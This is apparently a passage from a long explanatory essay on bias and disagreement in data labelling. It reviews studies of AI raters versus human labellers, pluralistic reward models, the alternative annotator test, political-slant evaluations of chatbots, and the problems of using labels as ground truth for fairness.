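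*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies the jury idea to chatbots. Its method learns a few basic scoring functions that all labellers share, and a set of weights for each labeller. Suppose one function rewards directness and another rewards warmth, and a response scores 6 on the first and 2 on the second. A labeller with weights of 0.75 for directness and 0.25 for warmth would give it 5, while one with the opposite weights would give it 3. The real functions are learned from the data and may have no simple meaning. The developer can then select a jury from these modelled labellers and adapt it over time, though the published version is a proof of concept.

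Ali and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons of ways to handle disagreement when training a chatbot. They trained models on five versions of the same toxicity ratings and measured how far toxicity fell:

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separate | 0.242 |
| The average rating of each reply | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
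| One person's rating of each reply | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging the ratings, which also discards the disagreement, did almost as well. Averages preserve how strongly people felt overall, which may matter more. This fits with another result: reducing the five-point ratings to a yes-or-no scale lowered the benefit from 0.242 to 0.198. The amount of data probably mattered too. People disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies, so the version that required full agreement could use only about 15% of them. An AI grader scored the results for toxicity, not for whether the models represented minority views better.

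A chatbot usually gives a user one answer, no matter how its reward model represents disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that a method designed to respect diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to a single target. If people want different things, the developer has to choose whether to serve the average person, protect the group that would be worst off or let users select the kind of answer they prefer.

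Even maximising average satisfaction may require knowing who gave which label, or at least what type of person did. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that preference datasets often lack this information. A developer who might later want to weight groups or choose a jury therefore has to store each person's labels separately from the start. This creates a privacy risk, because a detailed enough description can identify a labeller even without a name.

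## Would AI raters remove the bias?

A developer could try to avoid labellers' biases by using AI raters, language models that label data in place of people. AI raters label large datasets quickly and cheaply and don't get tired (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*). They can also spare people from reading abusive posts (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*).

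Models are also easier to test than people because they can score a large set of essays several times, which few examiners would agree to do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models each score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times.

### Nine models on a scale set by people

*Rating the Raters* tested nine models on the ten questions from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, using 70 of its comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. It fixed the comments' hatefulness at the values estimated from those ratings, then estimated each model's severity. All nine were less severe than the median person, which on this scale means they flagged hatefulness more readily.

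The gap was small for GPT-5.4 (0.18 logits) and large for Llama 3.3 70B (1.27). If the median person were equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring ratings, GPT-5.4 would choose the higher one about 54% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B about 78%. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily, which brought them closer to people.

The gap depended on the question, so a developer could not correct it with one adjustment. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity predicted. They were mostly less ready than predicted to label a comment as dehumanising or as a call for violence or genocide. One comment told an immigrant, with profanity, to learn the language. About 65% of people rated it as dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did.

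The gap also depended on whom a comment was about. In 82 of the 126 combinations of nine models and 14 target groups, the model's severity differed significantly from its usual level. About 13 such differences would be expected by chance, even at the loosest threshold the researchers used. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. These results don't show whether the models or the human labellers were wrong, because the scale was based on human ratings. If the labellers tended to miss hatred of Muslims, accurate models would look oversensitive to it.

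When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, so that genocide came first, four of the nine models, the least capable ones, were significantly less likely to flag hatefulness. The largest change was in GPT-OSS 120B, where a 50% chance of giving the higher rating would fall to about 35%.

The models also had a problem that their agreement did not reveal. On a working scale, each step up should need a more hateful comment than the step before, but the steps were out of order for the models' answers on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For example, if a scale with the answers "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" had a threshold of 1 for the first step and −1 for the second, a comment in the middle would get each extreme answer 42% of the time and "neutral" only 16%. "Neutral" would then not mark a middle level. Yet the models agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's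 alpha of 0.76. People had trouble with these questions too, and the human scale merges the five possible answers to each question into two.

### How AI raters differ from one another

Choosing an AI rater can matter as much as choosing an examiner. The 12 models in Sunkavalli's study correlated about equally well with human scores (between 0.47 and 0.56), but the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. All five changes to a newer version of a model shifted scores significantly, by up to 133 points. A school that changed versions between two exams could mistake that shift for a change in its students' performance.

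Asking the same model again made its scores more stable but not more accurate. Adjusting each model's severity to match human scores on 30 to 100 essays worked much better. In the worst case, it cut the share of false fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. But the adjustment treats people's average severity as correct. The human scores also came from online practice platforms that published no information about who marked each essay.

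Small changes to a prompt can also affect the ratings. Choi, Park and colleagues, in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven models the same items under prompts that differed only in a typo, a line break or a paraphrase. They fitted a graded response model, the relative of the Rasch model that Amidei and colleagues had used on human judges. To count as reliable, a model had to give stable scores across the prompts, and at least 70% of the variation in its quality estimates had to reflect real differences between items. Two of the seven models met both standards when judging whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. None met both when judging how understandable dialogue replies were or how complex chatbot responses were. More detailed criteria and step-by-step reasoning usually made scores more stable, though not for every model.

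Some developers save money by having AI raters label easy items and sending hard ones to people. This requires knowing which items are hard for the AI. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings by 17 small language models. They called a case hard if its ratings were far from what the Rasch model predicted from quality, severity and the criterion. The two groups agreed moderately about quality (a correlation of 0.37) but barely about which cases were hard (0.09). When the researchers kept only the human experts and the larger language models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the correlation for hard cases stayed at 0.09. The language models had trouble unusually often when checking a summary against its article, while people had trouble unusually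 often when judging its coherence. An item on which people readily agree may therefore need a human check if an AI labelled it.

### Whose views do AI raters reproduce?

Brown and colleagues compared three models' labels with those of individual people in four datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models agreed slightly more with some demographic groups than with others, but the largest difference was only about 5%, and the favoured group changed with the dataset. The models agreed more with white labellers about offensiveness and politeness, but less in one of the toxicity datasets. How much people disagreed about a text predicted whether a model would match a given person far better than that person's demographic group did.

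Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups isn't a substantial concern. That goes further than their evidence supports, because they used older models and combined everyone who wasn't white into one category. A small bias also matters more in an AI rater than in one of many human labellers, because a single model applies it to every item.

A model can be strongly biased in ways that have little to do with demographics. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small open models on tweets that people had already labelled. Mistral called 60% of the non-hateful tweets hateful, while Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive ones. All three understated opposition to abortion. People had labelled 67.5% of the tweets on the subject as opposed, but the models labelled only 28% to 44% that way and classed too many as neutral. A researcher who used the models' labels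 could report that the public debate was evenly divided.

Zephyr estimated that 43% of the tweets were hateful, which matched the human figure, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. Each kind of error affected 13.6% of all the tweets, so comparing only the totals would have hidden both.

### A test for replacing people

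Calderon and colleagues wanted a clear rule for deciding when an AI rater is good enough. Their alternative annotator test measures whether a model represents a group of labellers about as well as one of its members does:

1. Have at least three people and the model label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. Set one person aside. For each item, measure how closely that person's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and do the same for the model's label.
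3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because the model is cheaper. The suggested allowance is 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled labellers and 20 for experts.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly higher than this reduced figure. If so, the model wins against that person.
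6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for everyone, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the model does better than an expert on 20 of 100 items, worse on 25, and ties on 55. Counting ties, the model's share is 75% and the expert's is 80%. With the expert allowance, the model has to beat 60%, and it does so significantly (p of about 0.01 before the correction). With the allowance for crowd workers, it would have to beat 70%, and the same result would not be significant. A model can therefore pass even if it represents the group slightly worse than the people it replaces.

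Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed. Later models still can't routinely replace human labelers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to projects in which different people label different items. For each item, it draws three human labels, replaces one with the model's, and checks that agreement doesn't fall by more than a set margin. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the model-dataset pairings, or 47% when each used its best prompt. None passed on the Measuring Hate Speech data.

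A model can pass the test against a full pool of labellers and still fail it for a group within that pool. Four models passed against the full pool on the DICES chatbot safety ratings, but when Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for each of 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed among Latinx labellers.

### What if the human labels are biased?

The alternative annotator test scores a model on how well it matches people, whether or not they are right. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal rater under their test gives the majority's label, or the average if the labels are ratings, so a rater can't score higher by being more accurate than that.

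In the earlier example, four outsiders and a dialect speaker labelled 100 posts, and the outsiders mistook 20 friendly posts in the dialect for hostile ones. A model that labels every post correctly agrees with the speaker, but on those 20 posts each outsider agrees with the other four labellers more than the model does. The model therefore loses to all four outsiders, wins only one of the five comparisons, and fails the test. A model that makes the same mistake as the outsiders wins all five and passes.

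Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their version also can't detect errors that a model shares with people. In their simulations of shared errors, their version still rejected nearly all models that were less accurate than the people. But even the worst simulated labeller was right at least half the time, so the correct label remained the most common one on average. The simulations therefore don't cover posts that most people get wrong.

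The test works well when people are usually right. On a set of photographs with an independent answer key, the average person was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. No such key exists for hatefulness or helpfulness.

The case for AI raters is partly circular. Models acquire their standards from text that people wrote and, in many cases, from preference data that people labelled, and developers then check the models against more human labels. If labellers and models both favour confident answers, this shared bias will look like accuracy. If only the labellers have the bias, a model without it will be marked down. When Omar and colleagues simulated the second case, models that were better than the human labellers had a pass rate of 91%, compared with 100% when the models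 shared the bias.

Disagreement between models and people is hard to interpret for the same reason. The nine models that flagged hatefulness more readily than the median person may have been oversensitive, or people may have missed hateful content. A developer can make the comparison less circular by checking the model against people who are unlikely to share its likely blind spots, such as dialect speakers for posts in their dialect, but this requires hiring some of the people the model was meant to replace.

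### Changing one feature at a time

Defenders of AI raters can reply that developers can find some biases without human labels. As with the political joke described earlier, a developer can change only the group named in a post and see whether the model's label changes. If the group is irrelevant under the rule and the two labels differ, at least one must be wrong.

Such tests are much harder with people. Someone who sees both versions may remember the first, or guess the test's purpose and answer more carefully. Showing each version to a different group avoids this but reveals only the average difference between the groups. A model can label each version in a separate session with no memory of the other, so the developer can compare thousands of pairs.

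Suppose that a developer swaps "Muslims" and "Christians" in 1,000 posts and 120 labels change. Some of those changes may be random, so the developer should also run the original posts twice. If that changes 60 labels, equally often in each direction, but 100 of the 120 changes after the swap make the post about Muslims the hateful one, the model has a lean that randomness can't explain. (The numbers are invented.)

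A test meant to change one feature can change others too. The reversed questionnaire in *Rating the Raters* also left out an example of dehumanising language from the original, so question order may not explain the whole effect. Swapping groups can change the meaning of a post, since an insult may draw on the history of one group and make no sense for another. A model can also pass by labelling both versions equally badly. The method finds only the biases that someone thinks to test for.

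A developer who finds a bias in an AI rater may not be able to correct it. Kotte tried four prompts, including one that stressed safety and fairness and one that allowed step-by-step reasoning, and none corrected the errors in all three models. A developer also has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes. A small check may be enough to detect changes in severity. Rescoring the same 20 essays would have detected four of the five shifts between model versions in Sunkavalli's study, although the smallest shift needed about 100 essays.

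## Can labellers' judgements serve as ground truth for finding bias in models?

To test a model for bias, a developer needs something to compare its behaviour with, and people's judgements are a common choice. The argument for using them has three premises:

1. Bias is partly a matter of how a model treats people and how they perceive that treatment.
2. People can recognise bias when they see it.
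3. Combining many people's judgements cancels out their individual slants.

If all three are true, the combined judgement of enough people should be a sound standard, even though each of them is biased. The argument works well for some kinds of bias, such as perceived political slant, but badly for others, such as giving one group of users better replies than another.

### Political slant as users perceive it

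In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked users to judge the political slant of AI models. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, as Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. 10,007 Americans compared pairs of anonymised answers and made 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that respondents said which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias.

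On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. In one example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or whether executions deter crime.

The agreement between the parties suggests that people were not simply calling an answer biased whenever they disagreed with it, because Democrats should then have seen little slant to the left. The study is therefore good evidence of how Americans perceived these models. Users are the right judges of that, because their perception is what the study set out to measure.

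The respondents' ratings are much weaker evidence that the answers were wrong or unfair. Hall acknowledges that users may see a false answer as neutral and a true one as slanted. Respondents also judged slant by American standards, and an answer in favour of public health insurance might look left-wing in Texas and moderate in Canada.

People can't perceive every kind of bias, however. A chatbot user normally sees only the reply to their own question. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study of OpenAI's models, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) note that differences linked to users' names could reinforce stereotypes overall even if no single user detects them. If a chatbot suggests engineering to 60% of the men who ask for career ideas and 40% of the women, every reply may look sensible, so labellers who see one reply at a time have nothing to flag.

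### Do people recognise bias or expect it?

Even when bias is visible, people's reports of it may depend on what they have heard. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers told some people that ChatGPT was biased against their party. After a conversation with the chatbot, both Democrats and Republicans who had been told this were more likely to say that ChatGPT favoured the other side. Both groups can't have been right about the same chatbot, but the question asked about ChatGPT in general, so some may have repeated what they had been told without noticing any bias in the conversation. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall avoided this problem by hiding which model had written each answer.

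Hiding the author doesn't remove a reader's own loyalties. People on opposing sides tend to see the same news coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the "hostile media effect". *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested whether this perception comes from the text or from the reader's identity. Readers were more receptive to news from the other side after a language model had rewritten it to remove slanted language, so they were reacting at least partly to the text. But being more receptive to an article doesn't mean they judged its bias accurately.

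### How an unfair model can look fair

Combining labellers' judgements cancels out their individual biases only if those biases point in different directions. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot answers users in groups A and B equally well, and has labellers rate its replies from 1 to 7. Unbiased ratings would average 5.0 for replies to A and 4.6 for replies to B, so the chatbot serves B worse by 0.4 points.

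The labellers rate replies to A correctly but rate replies to B 0.3 points too high. Perhaps they assume that people in B want simpler answers, and so forgive replies that leave things out. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Replies to A | Replies to B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Labellers' shared error | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Average label** | **5.0** | **4.9** | **0.1** |

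In general:

measured gap = true gap − labellers' extra generosity towards B

Collecting more ratings only makes the wrong estimate more precise, as with any error that labellers share. If single ratings typically vary by one point, 10,000 ratings for each group give a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.13 for the gap between groups, far below the true gap of 0.4.

The same labelling error can make a fair model look biased. If replies to both groups deserve 5.0, these labellers give replies to A an average of 5.0 and replies to B 5.3, so the chatbot appears to serve A worse by 0.3 points. Judged by their measured gaps, the fair model would seem three times as biased as the unfair one. If the labellers were instead 0.3 points too harsh on replies to B, the fair model would appear biased against B.

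Acting on the measurement can do harm. A developer who adjusts the fair model until both groups' ratings are equal will make its replies to B 0.3 points worse.

Comparisons over time are safer. Suppose an update to the unfair model reduces the measured gap from 0.1 to 0, and the labellers are as generous to B as before. The true gap has then fallen from 0.4 to 0.3. The labels correctly show the improvement of 0.1, but not that three-quarters of the original gap remains.

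*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example of an error that differs between groups. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more. Average heights taken from their profiles would therefore exaggerate the difference between the sexes. Measuring people with a tape would reveal the exaggeration, but there is no equivalent check for labellers' ratings of helpfulness.

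### Testing the labellers

The developer can't work out both the true gap and the labellers' generosity from the measured gap alone. To measure the generosity separately, the developer can take a set of replies and randomly tell half the labellers that the user belongs to A and the other half that the user belongs to B. Both halves rate the same replies, so any difference between their average ratings must come from the labellers or from chance. If the replies get 0.3 points more when labellers believe that the user is in B, the developer can add this to the measured gap of 0.1 to get the true gap of 0.4. With 1,000 ratings of each version, the estimate of the labellers' generosity would have a margin of error of about 0.09 points.

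This correction assumes that a reply is equally good whoever receives it. That is reasonable for an explanation of long division, but not for advice on health screening, which should differ between men and women. The correction also assumes that labellers are as generous in the experiment as in their ordinary work.

A simpler solution is to hide the user's group. Labellers can't favour a group they don't know about, unless the prompt or reply reveals it. This works when they are judging whether a reply is accurate or clear, but not when the judgement depends on the group. For example, advice to become a nurse looks harmless by itself. A labeller can suspect a stereotype only after learning that the user is called Mary and that John was told to become a doctor.

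### Who decides what labellers can report?

A developer's choices also affect which biases the labels can reveal. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that recruitment, working conditions, the framing of the task and automated filtering all shape the "ground truth" before labellers see any items.

In *Whose Ground Truth?*, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) object that crowdsourcing platforms treat workers as interchangeable. They argue that experience of a problem can be a form of expertise, much as medical training is for someone who labels scans. In research they cite, among people who had experienced online abuse, women were more likely than men to identify it as abuse. They recommend choosing labellers by asking which communities a model will affect most, and which it could harm most if none of their members took part.

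Such expertise doesn't always correspond to demographic group. Denton and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Waseem in which hate speech labels that included the views of feminist and antiracist activists produced better-aligned models. Those activists had thought hard about the subject, which a random sample of women or Black people might not have.

Clients also have power over labellers. Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang studied this in 2020 among people who label images. According to Denton and colleagues' summary, workers tend to assume that clients know best, since clients supply the data and the categories. When an item is ambiguous, they try to guess how the client would label it, often without knowing what the labels are for. They also have a financial reason to do so. In a 2015 survey, 94% of crowd workers had had work rejected or gone unpaid for it.

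In bias tests, labellers can report only what the task lets them report. If the options are "offensive" and "not offensive", a labeller who notices that a chatbot gives women shorter career advice has no way to record it. Labellers may also agree with each other simply because they have all correctly guessed the client's view. Replacing them wouldn't help, because the problem comes from the categories and the relationship with the client.

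*Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026) goes further, arguing that labelling never uncovers an existing truth and that people instead construct the truth together. They therefore need a shared understanding of what the labels mean and what they are for. This is persuasive when labellers judge offensiveness, but less so when they judge whether a chatbot gave someone the wrong tax deadline. Even if people construct every standard, some may be better than others, and people can still apply one wrongly, just as a ruler can be too short even though people invented the metre.

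Jacobs and Wallach offer a more practical way to decide whether labels are good enough. They call fairness an "essentially contested" construct, meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. A developer should therefore state which understanding a test uses and defend that choice openly as a matter of values. The developer needs to do this before asking whether the labels measure fairness in that sense.

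Several of Jacobs and Wallach's checks apply directly to bias labels. Do the labels cover every relevant part of the construct, or only rude words? Do they vary with something irrelevant, such as dialect? Do they help predict things they should be related to, such as complaints from the group concerned? Jacobs and Wallach also warn against relying on agreement with another measure that nobody has properly validated. For example, a second panel equally generous towards B would seem to confirm the gap of 0.1.

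### Should experts decide?

One response to the doubts about ordinary labellers is to rely on experts, which works best when the expert can point to a standard that others can check. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) includes questions that an author with legal training based on American case law about when the law allows or requires different treatment. The answers depend on the law, so a survey of ordinary people would be a poor way to find them. In one question, a clothing shop bans headwear for employees. The correct answer is that the shop could refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap but might have to accommodate a hijab, because employers must make reasonable allowances for religious practice.

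No law defines which jokes demean people, so experts rely on judgement too when they label them. Waseem's study also found that amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both groups had been trained. That alone doesn't show which group was right. It would support the experts only if their labels did better on another test, such as matching the reactions of the people the posts were about.

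### Should the affected group decide?

If experience of prejudice is a form of expertise, a developer might let the people targeted by a comment decide whether it is hateful. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested how far members of a group agree about reclaimed slurs, insults that some of their targets now use with pride or affection. The researchers chose 100 social media posts for each of three words: an anti-gay slur, the n-word and the b-word. Between six and nine members of the relevant community labelled the posts for each word. Among other things, they judged whether the word was derogatory, whether a moderation system should report the post if its author belonged to the community, and whether it should do so if the author did not.

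Agreement was very low. The average Krippendorff's alpha across the questions was 0.15 for the anti-gay slur, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Agreement was highest on whether the word was derogatory, but even there alpha was never above 0.33.

Interviews suggest some reasons. A trans participant didn't feel entitled to reclaim the anti-gay slur, because it seemed to belong mainly to gay men who aren't trans. Others grew up outside the United States, where the words had different histories. Many posts also lacked context. One person took a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

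Chance and colleagues conclude that labels from members of the group aren't enough to produce a reliable standard. That is true of their data, but they used very few labellers, who had no training. They also recruited them through networks for people who work in AI, so the labellers may not represent their communities. The labellers may have broadly agreed on reporting outsiders' use of the n-word, even though alpha for that question was −0.06, because alpha can be low when one answer dominates. Both people interviewed about the word thought that only Black people should use it.

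The study also had no comparison group of outsiders, so it shows that community members disagree with one another, but not that outsiders would judge the posts as well as members do. A developer could still reasonably give the community the final say. But someone would have to decide what happens when four members want a post removed and two don't, and that decision determines which members' view prevails.

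Labels that disagree can still reveal a problem with a model. Chance and colleagues compared the share of labellers who wanted each post reported with the score it got from Perspective API, an automated moderation tool. For posts containing the n-word, the two differed by 0.42 on average when labellers assumed the author was Black, but by only 0.14 when they assumed the author wasn't. The tool therefore scored posts much as labellers did when they assumed the author wasn't Black. Part of the larger gap arises because the tool receives only the text, and the comparison relies on just six labellers. Even so, a platform can learn from it that the tool may silence Black users, which a single majority label for each post would not have shown.

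### Matched prompts

Developers can rely less on labellers if they test a chatbot as they would an AI rater, by changing only the group named in a prompt and comparing the replies. Eloundou and colleagues did this on a large scale with real ChatGPT conversations, changing the name stored for the user. One user asked for simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT assumed each meaning depended on the stored name.

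The difference was fragile. When the researchers changed "5" projects to "some" projects, the replies to both names followed the same pattern. Because replies also vary at random, the researchers subtracted pairs that ran against a stereotype from those that fitted it:

net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that reverse it

If 3% of pairs fit the stereotype and 2.5% reverse it, the net rate is 0.5%. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall. When users asked for a story, the rate was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and below 1% for the others.

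Matching the prompts establishes that the name caused the difference, but someone still has to judge whether the difference is harmful. Eloundou and colleagues had a language model make that judgement and compared its ratings with those of a diverse group of people. The two were strongly correlated for gender but less so for race. In one example involving race, the chatbot might recommend an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name. Some people would call that a stereotype and others a sensible guess, and matching the prompts doesn't show who is right.

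Matched prompts can also mislead when groups should be treated differently. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that in 32 of them, fairness means ignoring group differences. A model can get a perfect score on such a test by treating everyone alike, yet produce the false statement that the American military sets the same fitness requirements for men and women.

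Their own test includes questions that call for a distinction between groups as well as questions that don't. On the first kind, they calculate:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

Each question offers two groups and the option of treating them alike. A model that always chooses equal treatment therefore scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about a third. A second measure penalises models that make distinctions where they shouldn't.

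Four of the test's eight sections concern facts, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum. The other four depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a Lakota tribal member or a white American. The correct answer in the key is the white American, but Wang and colleagues accept that people with other values may prefer a different key. They advise against averaging the sections into one score because that would hide the value choices in the key.

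A low score can also have more than one explanation. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may have learned about a relevant difference but default to equal treatment as a shortcut. Asking ten models to identify any relevant differences before deciding significantly improved their results on four tests. A developer who saw only the original scores might have tried to teach the models facts they had already learned.

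Anthropic tests models for political bias with pairs of prompts that ask for help with the same topic from opposing points of view. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. An AI rater judged whether the two replies were equally helpful, thorough and well supported. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, two of Anthropic's models 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

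Here too, the result depends on what the rater counts as equal. Anthropic points out that almost no model would pass if words such as "although" had to appear at the same point in both replies, while comparing only length would miss loaded language. It chose a standard between these extremes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 and Claude applied the same instructions differently. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of replies that Claude failed, in which one reply was polite but never did what the user asked.

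AI raters agreed with one another on 92% to 94% of the pairs, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar test, but the AI raters could share the same errors. Even-handedness is also only one meaning of political neutrality. A model could write equally good essays for both sides on request and still favour one side when a user asks a neutral question. This may partly explain why xAI did well on this test although users in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall saw its models as the second most left-leaning. But the two studies probably tested different versions.

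### Explicit rules

A developer can write down what counts as bias and have raters check for it, rather than asking them whether a reply is biased. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several views are legitimate, and refusing to answer without good reason. An AI rater scored replies to about 500 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI's worst older model scored 0.138, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

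Rules make disagreements easier to discuss, because a critic can object to a particular clause. But applying them still takes judgement. To find one-sided coverage, a rater must decide which views are legitimate, and to find an unjustified refusal, a rater must know what OpenAI considers a good reason. OpenAI took its standard of objectivity from its own guidelines for model behaviour. Even the example answers it wrote to illustrate that standard didn't score zero for bias, so either those answers were slightly biased or the scoring was stricter than the standard.

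Small choices can reverse the findings of a rule-based test. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeats a Washington Post test that counted how often chatbots gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words. It reported that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. The replication changed one condition after another:

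| Conditions | GPT-5.5: left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8: left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions about style at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Questions on fringe positions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

These swings came from the instructions and the choice of questions, not from unreliable labels. An AI rater used in the replication matched the Post's own labels in 178 of 180 cases. The replication kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one, which is a sensible cut-off but still a judgement call. It removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, to which most conservatives would also say no.

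Changing the rule mattered just as much. When raters looked for any preference for the left, even in replies that gave both sides, they found one in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's replies. Both that figure and 15.8% accurately describe the model, so its critics and defenders could each quote the one that suits them.

Trained people can still disagree when given clear rules. In *CoBia*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner (2025) tested 11 language models for bias against 112 social groups and recruited four graduate students to check the AI raters' judgements. After training, each student judged 300 outputs, two using one AI rater's instructions and two using another's. Agreement within each pair was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 and 0.55).

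The two sets of instructions defined bias differently. The first exempted factual statements about a group if they had no unfair implications. The second counted an output as biased if it accepted that a negative opinion had some basis in reality, even when it blamed poverty or systemic racism. An output that linked a group's high crime rate to poverty could therefore be acceptable under the first definition and biased under the second.

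The students could show whether the AI raters applied their instructions as a person would. When the two raters disagreed about one class of outputs, for example, most of the students sided with the second rater in 83% of cases. But the students weren't testing the definitions, and four graduate students can't represent the views of 112 social groups.

### Measured outcomes

Bias can sometimes be measured by counting what happens to people, relying less on opinion. In an experiment cited by Eloundou and colleagues, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious job applications with randomly varied names. Applications with white-sounding names such as Emily got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names such as Lakisha. The experiment counted callbacks, so nobody had to rate the employers for prejudice. The only judgement needed was that a name shouldn't affect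 an applicant's chances, which few people would dispute.

Most outcome data don't come from such a clean experiment. Jacobs and Wallach describe American healthcare models that chose patients for programmes offering extra help. Developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs but had the models predict future costs, because costs were easy to measure. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients who were equally ill. In one model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. A developer who checked the predictions against actual costs could have found them accurate and missed the unfairness.

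Arrest records have a similar flaw. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Arrest records include innocent people and omit crimes the police never discover. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will appear more likely to reoffend even if they commit no more crimes than anyone else.

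Users' low expectations could hide the chatbot's worse service to group B, just as the labellers' generosity hid the gap. If a developer counts complaints, and people in B complain less readily because they expect poor service, complaint rates might be equal even though B gets worse replies.

Outcomes are most useful when the questions have definite answers and the developer keeps everything except the user's apparent group the same. For example, a developer could send the same 1,000 arithmetic questions under names associated with each group and count the wrong answers. Labellers' generosity couldn't affect the result. But this test doesn't measure condescension, and somebody still has to decide whether arithmetic is what matters to the chatbot's users.

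### When labels are adequate evidence of bias

Labels are most convincing for claims about people's reactions, and least convincing for claims about differences that the labellers can't see or might have helped to hide.

| Claim about a model | Can labels support it? | What the developer also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Users see its answers as slanted | Yes | A representative sample of users who don't know which model wrote each answer |
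| Members of a group find its replies demeaning | Yes, and they can show how far members disagree | Enough members of the group, with the context they would normally have |
| Its replies break a written rule | Yes, if the rule is clear | Test cases with known answers, and a public defence of the rule |
| Its replies to one group are worse | Only with a check on the labellers | Replies with the user's group hidden, or identical replies with only the group changed |
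| It treats groups differently over many conversations | Not if labellers see one reply at a time | Matched prompts, and a view on which differences are unfair |
| It leaves one group worse off | No | Outcome data that mean the same thing for each group |

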